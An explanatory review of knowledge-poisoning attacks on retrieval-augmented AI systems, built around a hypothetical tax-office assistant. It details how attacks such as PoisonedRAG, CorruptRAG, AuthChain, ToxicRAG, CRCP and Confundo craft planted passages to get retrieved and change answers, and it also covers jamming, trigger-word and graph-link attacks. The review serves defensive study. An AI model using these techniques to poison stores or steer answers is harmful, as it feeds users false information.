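# Security of retrieval knowledge bases used by AI systems: poisoning, signing of data, and access control

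## How an AI system uses a knowledge store, and who can attack it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering systems in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The collection and its search index are the knowledge store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dates the technique to 2020, when researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it. RAG compensates for the fact that language models' knowledge ends with their training data, past which they tend to produce plausible but false statements. An organisation can correct the system's answers by editing a file in the store, but anyone else who can edit that file can change the answers too. The answers also pass text from the store to whoever asks.

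A hypothetical tax office has an assistant that answers questions from 10,000 guidance notes. Some notes are public and explain deadlines, allowances and forms. Others are for staff only and cover topics such as how the office selects returns for audit or when an officer may waive a penalty. Taxpayers and staff use the same assistant.

### From guidance note to answer

During ingestion, before anyone asks a question, a program collects the notes, cuts each one into passages (or chunks), computes an embedding for each passage and stores it in an index. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in passage length, because a long passage can obscure its central point and a short one can lose the context that gives it meaning. If the program cuts a note between "the deadline is 31 January" and "for online returns", the first half will later reach the model without its condition.

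An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A separate model computes the embedding. The experiments in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) used an embedding model that turns every text, short or long, into 384 numbers.

Now a sole trader asks by what date she must file her return. The system computes an embedding of her question and compares it with the embeddings of the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

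$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_d\|}$$

Here e_q is the embedding of the question and e_d that of the passage. The numerator is their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when both vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector instead of 384, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on deadlines at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both vectors have length 1. A passage on inheritance tax at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Some systems rank by the dot product alone, so vector length also affects the score. If the inheritance tax passage were at (2, 0), it would point in the same direction but score 1.2 and rank above the passage on deadlines. *In RAG We Trust?* scales every vector to length 1 so that the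 two measures agree.

The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step compactly:

$$R(q,\mathcal{D})=\mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

E is the embedding model, σ is the similarity measure, and D_1 to D_N are the items in the store 𝒟. Many systems add a reranker, a model that compares the question more closely with a longer list of candidates before the final passages are chosen. If the tax office's notes make 60,000 passages and k is 5, then 59,995 passages play no part in this answer, even if they are true. The search ranks passages by similarity to the question, and similarity is no evidence that a passage is correct, up to date or written by someone authorized to write it.

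Finally, the system combines standing instructions, the five passages and the question into a prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* uses instructions that tell the model to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Tran and colleagues write the answer as y = F(q, R(q, 𝒟), P), where F is the language model and P is the instructions. What the model learned in training still affects the answer, so a retrieved passage may have to override it. The sole trader reads in the answer that her deadline is 31 January.

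*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes databases, graphs and memory records as knowledge stores, alongside text collections. The tax office might keep its allowances as database rows (tax year, allowance, amount) and its procedures as graph facts. Each graph fact links two things by a relation, such as a form and the relief that a taxpayer claims with it. A forger would then change a cell or add a link instead of writing a paragraph. Tran and colleagues consider it an open question whether such structure reduces the risk or merely shifts it.

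### Four properties that can fail

US federal law defines information security as the protection of integrity, confidentiality and availability (U.S. Code, *§ 3552. Definitions*). Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. A clerk in the tax office would violate integrity by changing 31 January to 31 March in the note on deadlines without authority over that note.

The statute treats authenticity as a part of integrity, but it is useful to separate the two for a knowledge store. The narrowest of several definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *authenticity* is "the property that data originated from its purported source." Authenticity fails when someone falsely uploads a new note under the name of the office's legal department. The 10,000 existing notes are unchanged, so a search for altered notes would find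 nothing. A note can also have both properties and still be false, for example if the legal department itself gets the deadline wrong.

Confidentiality means that restrictions on access and disclosure hold. It fails when a taxpayer asks how to avoid an audit and the assistant paraphrases the staff-only selection criteria, even if the taxpayer never opens the note that contains them. Availability means timely and reliable access. It fails when an index goes down on 31 January, and Xu and colleagues also count attacks that make a system refuse legitimate questions. A planted text could cause such refusals in the tax office while every server runs normally.

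### Five attackers

Published threat models describe an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and usually label attackers by what they know. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only ask questions and read answers, from white-box attackers, who can inspect internals such as model parameters or stored embeddings. It divides each group by whether the attacker already knows some of the data, which gives four types. The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), it describes an attacker who prepares a document without even using the target model's answers. For the owner of a store, it is more practical to sort attackers by capability, because an owner can grant or withhold permissions but has little control over what a stranger knows.

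An outside contributor is an attacker with no account at the tax office, who can only offer text and wait for ingestion to pick it up, for example from a public forum of tax advisers that the office decided to include. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) puts anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload to a crowd-sourced collection in this position, and *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) adds third-party data integrations and public feeds. The contributor cannot change or delete the office's own notes, so the true note on deadlines stays in the store and competes for a place in the top five. *ToxicRAG* assumes that its attacker can add one document per target question, but leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow that. If the tax office ingests only notes by its own staff, the outside contributor has no way in.

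An insider with write access can alter or delete the true note, leaving no passage to contradict the false one. The search software will not prevent this. *TriShieldRAG* points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a common vector search tool, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The surrounding system has to enforce those rules, and they will allow changes by a clerk whose job includes editing notes.

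Suppose next that the tax office receives monthly updates from the finance ministry. An attacker who takes over the ministry's publishing account, known as a compromised publisher, needs no access to the tax office. The false note arrives by the usual route under the ministry's name, and every other office that subscribes to the updates ingests it too. Defences that rely on the sender's identity have the most trouble with this kind of attacker.

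A user can obtain information she isn't permitted to read without changing anything in the store. She asks the assistant questions, as she is entitled to, and collects the answers. This works when the assistant has broader permissions than she does. If it can search all 10,000 notes on her behalf, she in effect borrows its access. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy. Even learning that a document exists can be useful to an attacker. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose answers might reveal that a certain diagnosis is in the store, and so expose a named patient. In the tax office, the equivalent would be revealing that there is an internal note about a particular company.

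Finally, the office may rent its index from a cloud provider. The provider then holds the vectors, and often the passages as well, and can observe the searches. Anyone who holds the vectors may be able to recover much of the text behind them. The provider, or an intruder on its machines, can also leave passages out of the results or alter them. *In RAG We Trust?* studies an attacker who rewrites passages after the search and before the prompt, for instance through a compromised cache, without changing the index or either model. The tax office could not detect such an attack by inspecting its original notes, because they would be unchanged.

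### How this differs from poisoning training data

In machine learning, poisoning usually means an attack on training. Slides by Vassilev for NIST list it among training-time attacks, in which the attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe their attack on knowledge stores, *PoisonedRAG*, as the first of its kind and stress that it does not change the training data of the language model or the retriever.

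A poisoned training set has no effect until someone trains a model on it, but a false note in the tax office's knowledge store takes effect as soon as ingestion finishes. The next sole trader to ask may then receive the wrong date. Nobody has to retrain the model, and the attacker needs no access to its weights, as Mu and colleagues note. However, the note affects only those answers for which it enters the top-k, while behaviour that a model has learned carries over to every system built on that model.

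The office can also delete the false note from the index, so that the next search cannot return it. A trained model has no such entry to delete, because training spreads the influence of an example over a great many weights. Until the office deletes the note, the poison can persist across queries and sessions, as Xu and colleagues observe. Removal may not be easy, because someone has to notice the wrong answer, find the passage behind it and clear any copies from caches and backups. Deleting the note also does not help taxpayers who have already missed the deadline.

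The distinction is less clear in one case, because the embedding model used for search is itself trained. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that implant a trigger in this model, so that questions containing the trigger retrieve passages the attacker chose. Deleting those passages does not remove the trigger from the model.

### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report the strength of a poisoning attack as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. For M target questions Q_i with chosen answers R_i:

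$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the system's answer to } Q_i \text{ matches } R_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an attacker picks 20 questions about deadlines and the assistant gives the planted date for 14 of them, the ASR is 70 percent. Because the attacker picked the questions, the ASR does not estimate how many of the assistant's answers are false overall.

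Zou and colleagues counted a match whenever the target answer appeared inside the generated answer, because requiring identical strings would treat a name and a sentence containing that name as different answers. This rule can miscount. If the planted date is 31 March, the answer "31 January, not 31 March" counts as a match even though it gives a different date. Zou and colleagues therefore also read the answers themselves, for five language models and two versions of their attack, and the two counts differed by one to eight percentage points.

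The ASR doesn't capture other kinds of damage. If planted text leads the assistant to answer 5 April, or to give no date, the sole trader is badly served but the ASR for 31 March stays at zero. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* considers an attacker who wants failures short of an open refusal, and counts an attack as successful only if the planted document reaches the top-k and then causes such a failure.

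All this makes rates from different papers hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Otherwise, the comparison is like one between three-year survival under an old drug and two-year survival under a new one. The paper is mainly about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but its argument also applies to attacks on knowledge stores. Zou and colleagues insert five passages per target question by default, while *ToxicRAG* and *Beyond Explicit Refusals* allow a single document. If the tax office lets an outsider add at most one document, a rate measured with five insertions does not apply to that outsider.

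## What knowledge poisoning is and how a planted passage changes an answer

Knowledge poisoning means deliberately placing or altering content in a knowledge store so that the system gives particular answers an attacker wants. The content does not have to be false. Deleting content, such as a true note on deadlines, also counts because it alters what the store contains. The definition also applies to the memory an AI agent keeps between tasks.

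### Neighbouring problems

Suppose the tax office's assistant starts telling sole traders that their deadline is 31 March. A clerk may have mistyped the month in a note the assistant uses, or an attacker may have planted the note. The wording could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell an honest error from poisoning by the text alone. The office would correct the note either way, but only poisoning gives it a reason to look for other notes from the same author.

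Outdated content was true when someone wrote it. A note on allowances, for example, goes out of date when the rates change, even if nobody edits it. Someone poisons the knowledge base if they upload last year's note under a new date, or delete this year's, so that the assistant quotes the old allowance.

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model reads. A poisoned passage usually makes a claim instead, such as that the deadline is 31 March, and the model repeats it as fact. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of text against a detector designed for prompt injection. It caught 95 percent of the injected instructions but only 10 percent of the texts from their own poisoning attack, CorruptRAG. In the CorruptRAG test, it also flagged 20 percent of the harmless texts. The two categories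 can overlap, because injection describes the form of the text, and poisoning describes where it is planted and what the attacker wants it to do. For example, an instruction planted in the knowledge base to make the assistant answer 31 March is both poisoning and injection.

Some attacks plant a text only to make the system refuse to answer, which harms availability. Zhang and colleagues list these attacks with poisoning, which also begins with a planted text but gives the taxpayer an answer that the attacker chose.

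### Two borderline cases

Suppose the finance ministry once extended a deadline to 31 March for traders in a flooded district. Someone posts an accurate report of the extension on a forum that feeds the office's knowledge base. The post opens with the general question about deadlines and names the district only in its last line. The assistant then gives 31 March to a trader who lives elsewhere. Every sentence in the post is true, but this is poisoning because its author arranged them to produce a false answer. If a clerk had posted the same text to help flooded traders, it would be a badly presented note. A filter that checks each sentence against known facts would pass the post in both cases.

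The second case is a company's promotional page. A maker of accounting software praises its product on its website, and the office's ingestion program collects the page. When a taxpayer asks which software she can use to file, the assistant recommends that product. Zou and colleagues include answers that favour one brand among an attacker's possible goals. But if the company wrote the page for its customers and had no part in its collection, it was not trying to steer the assistant, and the office chose a poor source. The company would be trying to steer the assistant if it found out which sites the office collects and rewrote the page around taxpayers' likely questions to get its product recommended.

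Whether the rewritten page is poisoning depends on the office's rules for contributors. The page seems to fit the definition, but so do the notes that the office's own staff edit every day so that the assistant gives the answers they want. The staff are not attackers because they have permission. A vendor the office invited to describe its product under its own name also has permission, but a vendor who passes off advertising as neutral guidance does not.

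### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, treats poisoning as an optimisation problem. For M target questions Q_i with target answers R_i, the attacker looks for a set Γ of planted texts, N per question, that maximises the attack success rate:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\right]$$

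Here 𝒟 ∪ Γ is the store with the planted texts added, and ℰ(Q_i; 𝒟 ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages the search returns from it. The rate depends only on the answers, not on whether the planted texts are true.

The attacker cannot solve this problem directly, because Zou and colleagues assume that she can neither read the store nor query its language model. They therefore derive two conditions for a single planted text P, aimed at a question Q and an answer R:

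$$P\in\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{(retrieval condition)}$$

$$\mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R\qquad\text{(generation condition)}$$

The retrieval condition requires P to be in the top-k, since otherwise the model never receives it. The generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when P is its only context. In a real attack, the context will usually include other passages too, but Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. They call both conditions necessary, but strictly only the retrieval condition is, because several texts might produce the target answer together even if none does so alone.

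The conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question will rank high but contains no answer, while one that makes a good case for 31 March may rank low because its wording is far from the question's. Zou and colleagues therefore join two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means putting one text after the other.

Part I contains the false claim. The attacker uses a language model of their choice to write it, by default in about 30 words. The attacker then checks whether a model that sees only I gives the target answer, and generates a new version if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

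Part S makes the text similar to the target question. If the attacker does not know the embedding model, she uses the question as S, since no other text would be more similar to it. If she has the model's parameters, she can change the words of S step by step to raise the similarity score of the whole text. The resulting text often begins with a string of unrelated words.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone, using the question itself as S. The table gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the share of planted texts that reached the top five.

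| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and I together | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |
| S alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| I alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |

Part S alone was always retrieved but almost never produced the target answer, so retrieval alone is not enough to change an answer. Whether S is needed depends on the question set. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the false claim was close enough to the question to be retrieved without S. An ordinary false statement that was not written to be retrieved can therefore sometimes do the same damage.

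### Design and results of the PoisonedRAG experiments

The three question sets in the table are public benchmarks. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with stores built from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO comes with one built from web documents. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each set, all with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The search returned five passages for each question.

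They tested eight language models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 correctly answered 70 percent of the questions from Natural Questions, 80 percent from HotpotQA and 83 percent from MS-MARCO. When an attacker who did not know the embedding model planted texts among the 2,681,468 clean ones in the Natural Questions store, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions. Across all eight models, this rate was 88 to 97 percent on Natural Questions, 93 to 99 percent on HotpotQA and 89 to 96 percent on MS-MARCO.

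The models were from 2022 and 2023, and the setup lacked the reranking and other steps covered in the next section. The system also failed on 30 percent of the Natural Questions items before any attack. On those questions, there may have been little in the knowledge base or the model's training to contradict the planted texts.

The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3 percent of the 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and the planted texts changed none of the answers. So if the tax office tests its assistant with a random sample of questions, it will probably find nothing wrong.

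Some attacks failed because the planted text mentioned the true answer. One text gave a new name to an ion "typically known as the acetate ion", and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate ion". Other attacks failed because a clean passage among the top five retrieved contained the correct answer.

### Why a large store gives little protection

Five planted texts among 2.7 million can be enough to change an answer. The model receives only the top-k retrieved texts, and an attacker can write a text that lies close to a question they expect users to ask. Models also tend to adopt what their context states.

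Take the sole trader's question about her deadline for filing online, with k = 5. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Rank | Before the attack | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86: online filing, 31 January | 0.91: planted, 31 March | 0.91: planted, 31 March |
| 2 | 0.84: tax calendar, 31 January | 0.86: online filing, 31 January | 0.90: planted, 31 March |
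| 3 | 0.80: penalties for late filing | 0.84: tax calendar, 31 January | 0.89: planted, 31 March |
| 4 | 0.78: how to register | 0.80: penalties for late filing | 0.88: planted, 31 March |
| 5 | 0.75: paying in instalments | 0.78: how to register | 0.87: planted, 31 March |

One planted passage pushes the note on instalments out of the retrieved text, but that note didn't matter for this question. The retrieved text now contains the false date once and the true date twice. Five planted passages push out everything else, and the model then has no source for the true date, 31 January, except its training.

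Now the office adds 600,000 passages on customs duty, making the store eleven times as large. None of them scores above 0.6 for this question, so the table stays the same. New passages can help only if they score high enough to enter the top five and state the correct date. The result depends on how many true passages lie close to the question, and even a large store may have few. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the relevance of the top five passages for each of 50 items from Natural Questions, without any attack. For most questions, it judged fewer than three of the five relevant.

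Zou and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate depends on the number of planted passages among the five. On Natural Questions, it was 48 percent with one, 76 percent with two, 84 percent with three, 90 percent with four and 100 percent with five. An attacker therefore does not need a majority of the passages to succeed, though these rates do not predict the result for a particular tax question.

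The attacker also doesn't need the exact wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question in five ways after planting the texts, the success rate fell from 97 to 87 percent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 percent on MS-MARCO. An attacker targeting a tax office could easily guess the common questions.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models adopt what their context states. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) tested this claim on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval, by replacing the correct answer in genuine documents with a wrong one and mixing the altered documents with an equal number of correct ones. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 17.9 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 37.6 percent and GPT-4 in 41.1 percent. When three quarters of the documents were correct, the rate for GPT-4o was 2.5 percent. So a model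 that can answer a question correctly without retrieval mostly still does so when its context also contains the correct answer.

That resistance dropped sharply when the altered documents also cited institutional endorsements and recent dates. GPT-4o then gave the wrong answer in 55.5 percent of cases when half the documents were correct, and in 46.1 percent when three quarters were correct. The tax office has another reason to be cautious, because it built its store partly for facts that change every year or that no model learned in training.

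Direct tests of store size are consistent with the argument, though none is conclusive. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a Wikipedia store of 21,015,324 texts, almost eight times the size of the original Natural Questions store, and still reached a 95 percent success rate on the same questions. The larger store also divided its articles differently, so size was not the only change. *ToxicRAG* expanded one HotpotQA store from 1,000 to 100,000 documents by adding randomly chosen ones. The success of its attack varied less than that of CorruptRAG, but each result comes from a single run.

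Retrieving more passages for each question lowers the attack's success rate more than storing more passages does. When the model read 50 passages for each question instead of 5, with five planted texts per question in both cases, the success rate of PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA fell from 99 to 41 percent. This is still far from safe, and the model has to process ten times as many passages.

### Attacks with a single document

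By default, PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, which is hard for an outside contributor to do and gives the store's owner five chances to notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to one text. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was between 52 and 69 percent, depending on the model.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the target question as the first part of the text and changes the second. The planted text mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated and presents the target answer as the current one. In the tax office, the attacker would write that the January deadline no longer applies. The two true notes in the top five would then seem to date from an earlier year, although they outnumber the planted one. The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance, but a tax deadline is easy to look up.

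A second version has a language model rewrite this text as connected prose, so that it also affects answers to related questions. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four GPT models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, using 100 questions from each of the same three sets. The success rates were between 84 and 98 percent, and they stayed similar when the search returned 30 passages instead of five.

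AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, targets questions that combine several facts. For example, a taxpayer might ask which form a sole trader needs to claim a relief after hiring her first employee. The attack uses a language model to extract what the user wants to know, the things the question mentions and the relations between them. The model then writes a document covering all of these relations, so the document resembles the question more closely than others that each cover only one. Finally, the model adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date.

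With one document per question, AuthChain's average success rate across six models was 87.0 percent on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 percent on Natural Questions. Removing either the chain of evidence or the appeal to authority lowered the average by more than 18 points. Three rounds of related dialogue before the target question also reduced success with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA from 90 to 61 percent.

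*ToxicRAG* retested these attacks with one document each, on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its own attack adds a false story about why the old answer stopped being true. The table shows the range across models on Natural Questions.

| Attack, one document per question | Earlier result | Retest in *ToxicRAG* |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–69% (Zhang and colleagues); 44–67% (*One Shot Dominance*) | 30–46% |
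| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89–97% (Zhang and colleagues) | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% (Zhang and colleagues) | 73–77% |
| AuthChain | 74–81% (*One Shot Dominance*) | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | none | 86–91% |

CorruptRAG's template lost more than 30 points, while AuthChain's result stayed about the same. The ranking of the attacks is uncertain because the retest differed from the original experiments. Its store for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 clean passages, the attacks may have been tested on different questions, and each figure comes from one run. The finding that one document can be enough to change an answer is much better supported, since three groups reached it with different models.

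In the retest, a planted document ranked first for 90 percent of questions under PoisonedRAG and only 47 percent under ToxicRAG, but ToxicRAG succeeded far more often. Once a passage is in the top five, its content seems to matter more than its rank.

### Trigger words and forced refusals

These attacks all need a target question. Phantom, introduced by Chaudhari and colleagues in 2024, uses trigger words instead. Zhang and colleagues describe how its planted texts steer answers to questions containing the trigger towards biased or harmful output. In the tax office, the trigger might be a company's name. The planted text must then meet the retrieval condition for any question containing that name, whether about the company's address or its tax record. To remain unnoticed, the text should also stay out of the top-k for all other questions. Because the attacker cannot foresee each question,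 she gives up control over exact answers and aims for a general slant, such as hostility to the company.

In a jamming attack, the planted text must still be retrieved, but the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer instead of giving a chosen answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov described these attacks in 2024 and called the planted texts blocker documents. According to *One Shot Dominance*, their methods include planting instructions and optimising the choice of tokens, which are the word fragments that a model processes. Jamming is easier than poisoning in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need a plausible false answer. Many systems are also instructed to admit when the passages contain no answer, so a refusal looks normal and gives the user no obvious sign of an attack.

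One of Zou and colleagues' comparisons shows how close the two kinds of attack can be. They planted strings of random characters, optimised to lie near the target question. On Natural Questions, these strings filled 99 percent of the top-five places but produced the target answer only 1 percent of the time. The attack failed as poisoning, but it might have been enough for someone who only wanted to silence the assistant, because the model had hardly any useful passages left and was instructed to answer "I don't know" in that situation.

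### False links in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales), and a system answers questions by following chains of them. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can inspect the graph and add a few triples per question, but cannot change or delete existing ones. Every new triple must use entities and relations already in the graph, so that no unfamiliar name reveals it. Unlike CorruptRAG's attacker, this one does not know the correct answer.

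First, a language model generates plausible wrong answers, which the attacker matches to entities in the graph. A second model, trained on the graph, generates sequences of relations that could lead from the subject of the question to an answer. The attacker then adds whatever triples are missing from a chain that ends at a wrong answer. For example, if the question is which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in, adding a single link between Manchester and England completes a chain to the wrong answer, the United Kingdom.

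Zhao and colleagues tested four systems on two sets of questions. For over 90 percent of the attacked questions, the search returned at least one planted triple, so the retrieval condition is about as easy to meet in a graph as in a collection of texts. Answers became substantially worse, but the models did not accept every planted triple they received, and sometimes disregarded one that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also more sensitive to the poison, probably because the ability to follow a chain of facts to its end works just as well when one of the facts is false.

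## How well poisoning works in realistic systems

The PoisonedRAG experiments stored each short planted text as one passage, ran a single similarity search and gave the results straight to the model. A system in daily use often also splits documents into passages and reranks the search results, and it may combine two kinds of search or let the model search again. In 2026, several groups repeated the attacks with such steps added. Some older attacks then failed most of the time, but attacks designed for the extra steps still succeeded.

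### Splitting and reranking

Suppose an attacker posts a page on a tax forum that opens with a taxpayer's likely question about filing deadlines and gives a false date three sentences later. If the ingestion program splits the page between the question and the date, the passage that resembles the taxpayer's question won't contain the date, and the passage with the date may not be retrieved because it resembles the question less.

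Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure this loss with a signal retention rate. For a question q and a planted document D, they divide the similarity score of the best passage c cut from D by the score of the whole document:

$$\mathrm{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}(q,c)}{\mathrm{sim}(q,D)}$$

A value of 1 means that splitting did not weaken the attack. With passages of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions was 0.32. Nie and colleagues found that a passage needs a value of about 0.70 to get past a reranker reliably.

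Rerankers also make poisoning harder. A text that merely repeats the question scores well in an embedding search, but rerankers tend to favor coherent passages that contain an answer. In a system with GPT-4o and search alone, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 88 percent of the Natural Questions items, but adding splitting and reranking reduced this to 13 percent. The success rate of Joint-GCG, an attack that adjusts a text word by word against both the search and the answering model, fell from 94 to 32 percent.

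These drops may be smaller in systems that use longer passages, which would split fewer planted texts. A passage of 128 characters has only about 20 words, and the longest that Nie and colleagues tested, 512 characters, has about 85. The main comparison adds splitting and reranking together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

Nie and colleagues then built an attack for the full pipeline, called CRCP. A language model drafts the planted document. The attacker's program cuts the draft into passages of several lengths, shifts the cut points, scores every resulting passage with a search model and a reranker, and replaces words to raise the scores. The goal is for each passage to contain both the subject of the question and the false answer. CRCP succeeded on 92 percent of the same items in the full pipeline, and on roughly 70 to 85 percent with 128-character passages. The attacker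 needs open models similar to the target's, or at least the reranker's scores, which an outside contributor to the tax office might not have. According to the paper's text, the reranker score matters most to the attack, but its figures show a larger drop without the coherence term, so the most important component is unclear.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume a weaker attacker, who can neither inspect nor query the target. They train a small language model to write planted texts and reward it for how well each text works against a simulated system. Because the target may split documents into chunks, they cut each text at a random point and score the better half. They also test each text against rephrased versions of the question. The finished texts average 31 words, and the attacker hides one inside an ordinary document.

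The system used to test the Confundo attack split documents into passages of 128 tokens, about 100 words, and gave the top three to the model. Confundo succeeded 88 percent of the time when Llama 3 8B answered questions about the Harry Potter novels. The next best attack, AuthChain, succeeded 54 percent of the time. Rephrasing the questions lowered Confundo's success by 7 percent and that of the older attacks by 40 to 50 percent.

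The two papers reach different conclusions about reranking. When Hu and colleagues added a reranker, Confundo still succeeded 78 percent of the time, and AuthChain did no worse than before. They explain that the order of the passages hardly affects the answer. This would make sense if their reranker mostly reordered passages that the model would have received anyway. In Nie and colleagues' system, the reranker decided which candidates reached the model, so a low score kept a planted passage out. If this explanation is right, the tax office would gain little from a reranker that only sorts its top five passages.

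### Keyword search and the subject of the store

Many systems use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this stops planted documents. The combined score of a document d for a question q is

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

where v̂ is the embedding similarity and b̂ is the score from BM25, a standard formula that rates documents by the words they share with the question. Both run from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between them.

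Thornton's attack plants two documents. One is mostly harmless and links an everyday subject, such as account recovery, to the subject of the attack. The other contains harmful instructions, such as how to switch off a login check. The attack counts as an overall success only if both documents appear in the results for the target question and stay out of them for most harmless questions.

The first store held 67,941 documents from a security forum. With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks, but only 3 attacks also met the condition on harmless questions. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, but none met that condition. Thornton reports this as a success rate of zero and describes the store itself as the defence. However, an attacker who does not mind being noticed would be satisfied with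 this result, because the planted documents were retrieved every time. Thornton attributes the difference between the stores to vocabulary, since security terms are unusual in an encyclopedia. The small Wikipedia sample may also matter, because it contains few genuine articles on computer security to compete with the planted ones.

Adding keyword matching to the security forum's search reduced the 19 successful retrievals to none at all three values of α tested. Thornton then optimised the documents for both kinds of search. Both documents were retrieved in all 25 trials, and 20 to 44 percent of the trials succeeded overall. Thornton compares these figures with the earlier 38 percent (19 of 50) and concludes that hybrid search still makes the attack harder. But the 38 percent counts retrieval alone, and the comparable figure for overall success is 6 percent. Thornton also tested the adapted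 attack on a sample of 2,000 documents, where planted text has less competition. The experiment therefore does not establish whether hybrid search helps against an attacker who expects it.

Keyword search probably does little to stop attacks like PoisonedRAG, which include the question in the planted text and so match its keywords. Hu and colleagues found that both a pure keyword search and a hybrid engine retrieved Confundo's texts almost every time.

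The attacker's knowledge of the store seems to matter more. In a small trial on 156,777 documents from a network security company, Thornton first planted three texts written for a different store, and the search returned none of them. Texts optimised with the embedding model used by the company's store ranked first or second in all three cases.

### Systems that search again or compare passages

In the systems described so far, the model reads a handful of passages once and answers. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compares this standard design with three others, using GPT-5-mini in all four. In an agentic system, the model decides what to search for and whether to search again. For example, after finding 31 March, the tax office's assistant could also look up the tax calendar. In a debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, and another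 copy writes the final answer. A recursive system receives far more text, typically about 2,600 passages in total, taken from every article that appeared in the first search. The model writes small programs to filter and compare the passages, and passes portions of them to other copies of itself.

Korn planted one document for each of 921 questions from Natural Questions. In one condition, the document was a plain false passage, which could also represent an honest error in the knowledge base. In the other, it was a CorruptRAG text, which presents the correct answer as outdated. The success rates below cover only the questions that each system answered correctly without an attack, while the last two columns cover all 921.

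| System | Correct without attack | Success, plain false passage | Success, CorruptRAG | Gives both answers, CorruptRAG | Wrong answers, CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% | 10.9% | 668 |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% | 18.2% | 270 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% | 52.2% | 14 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 1.5% | 269 |

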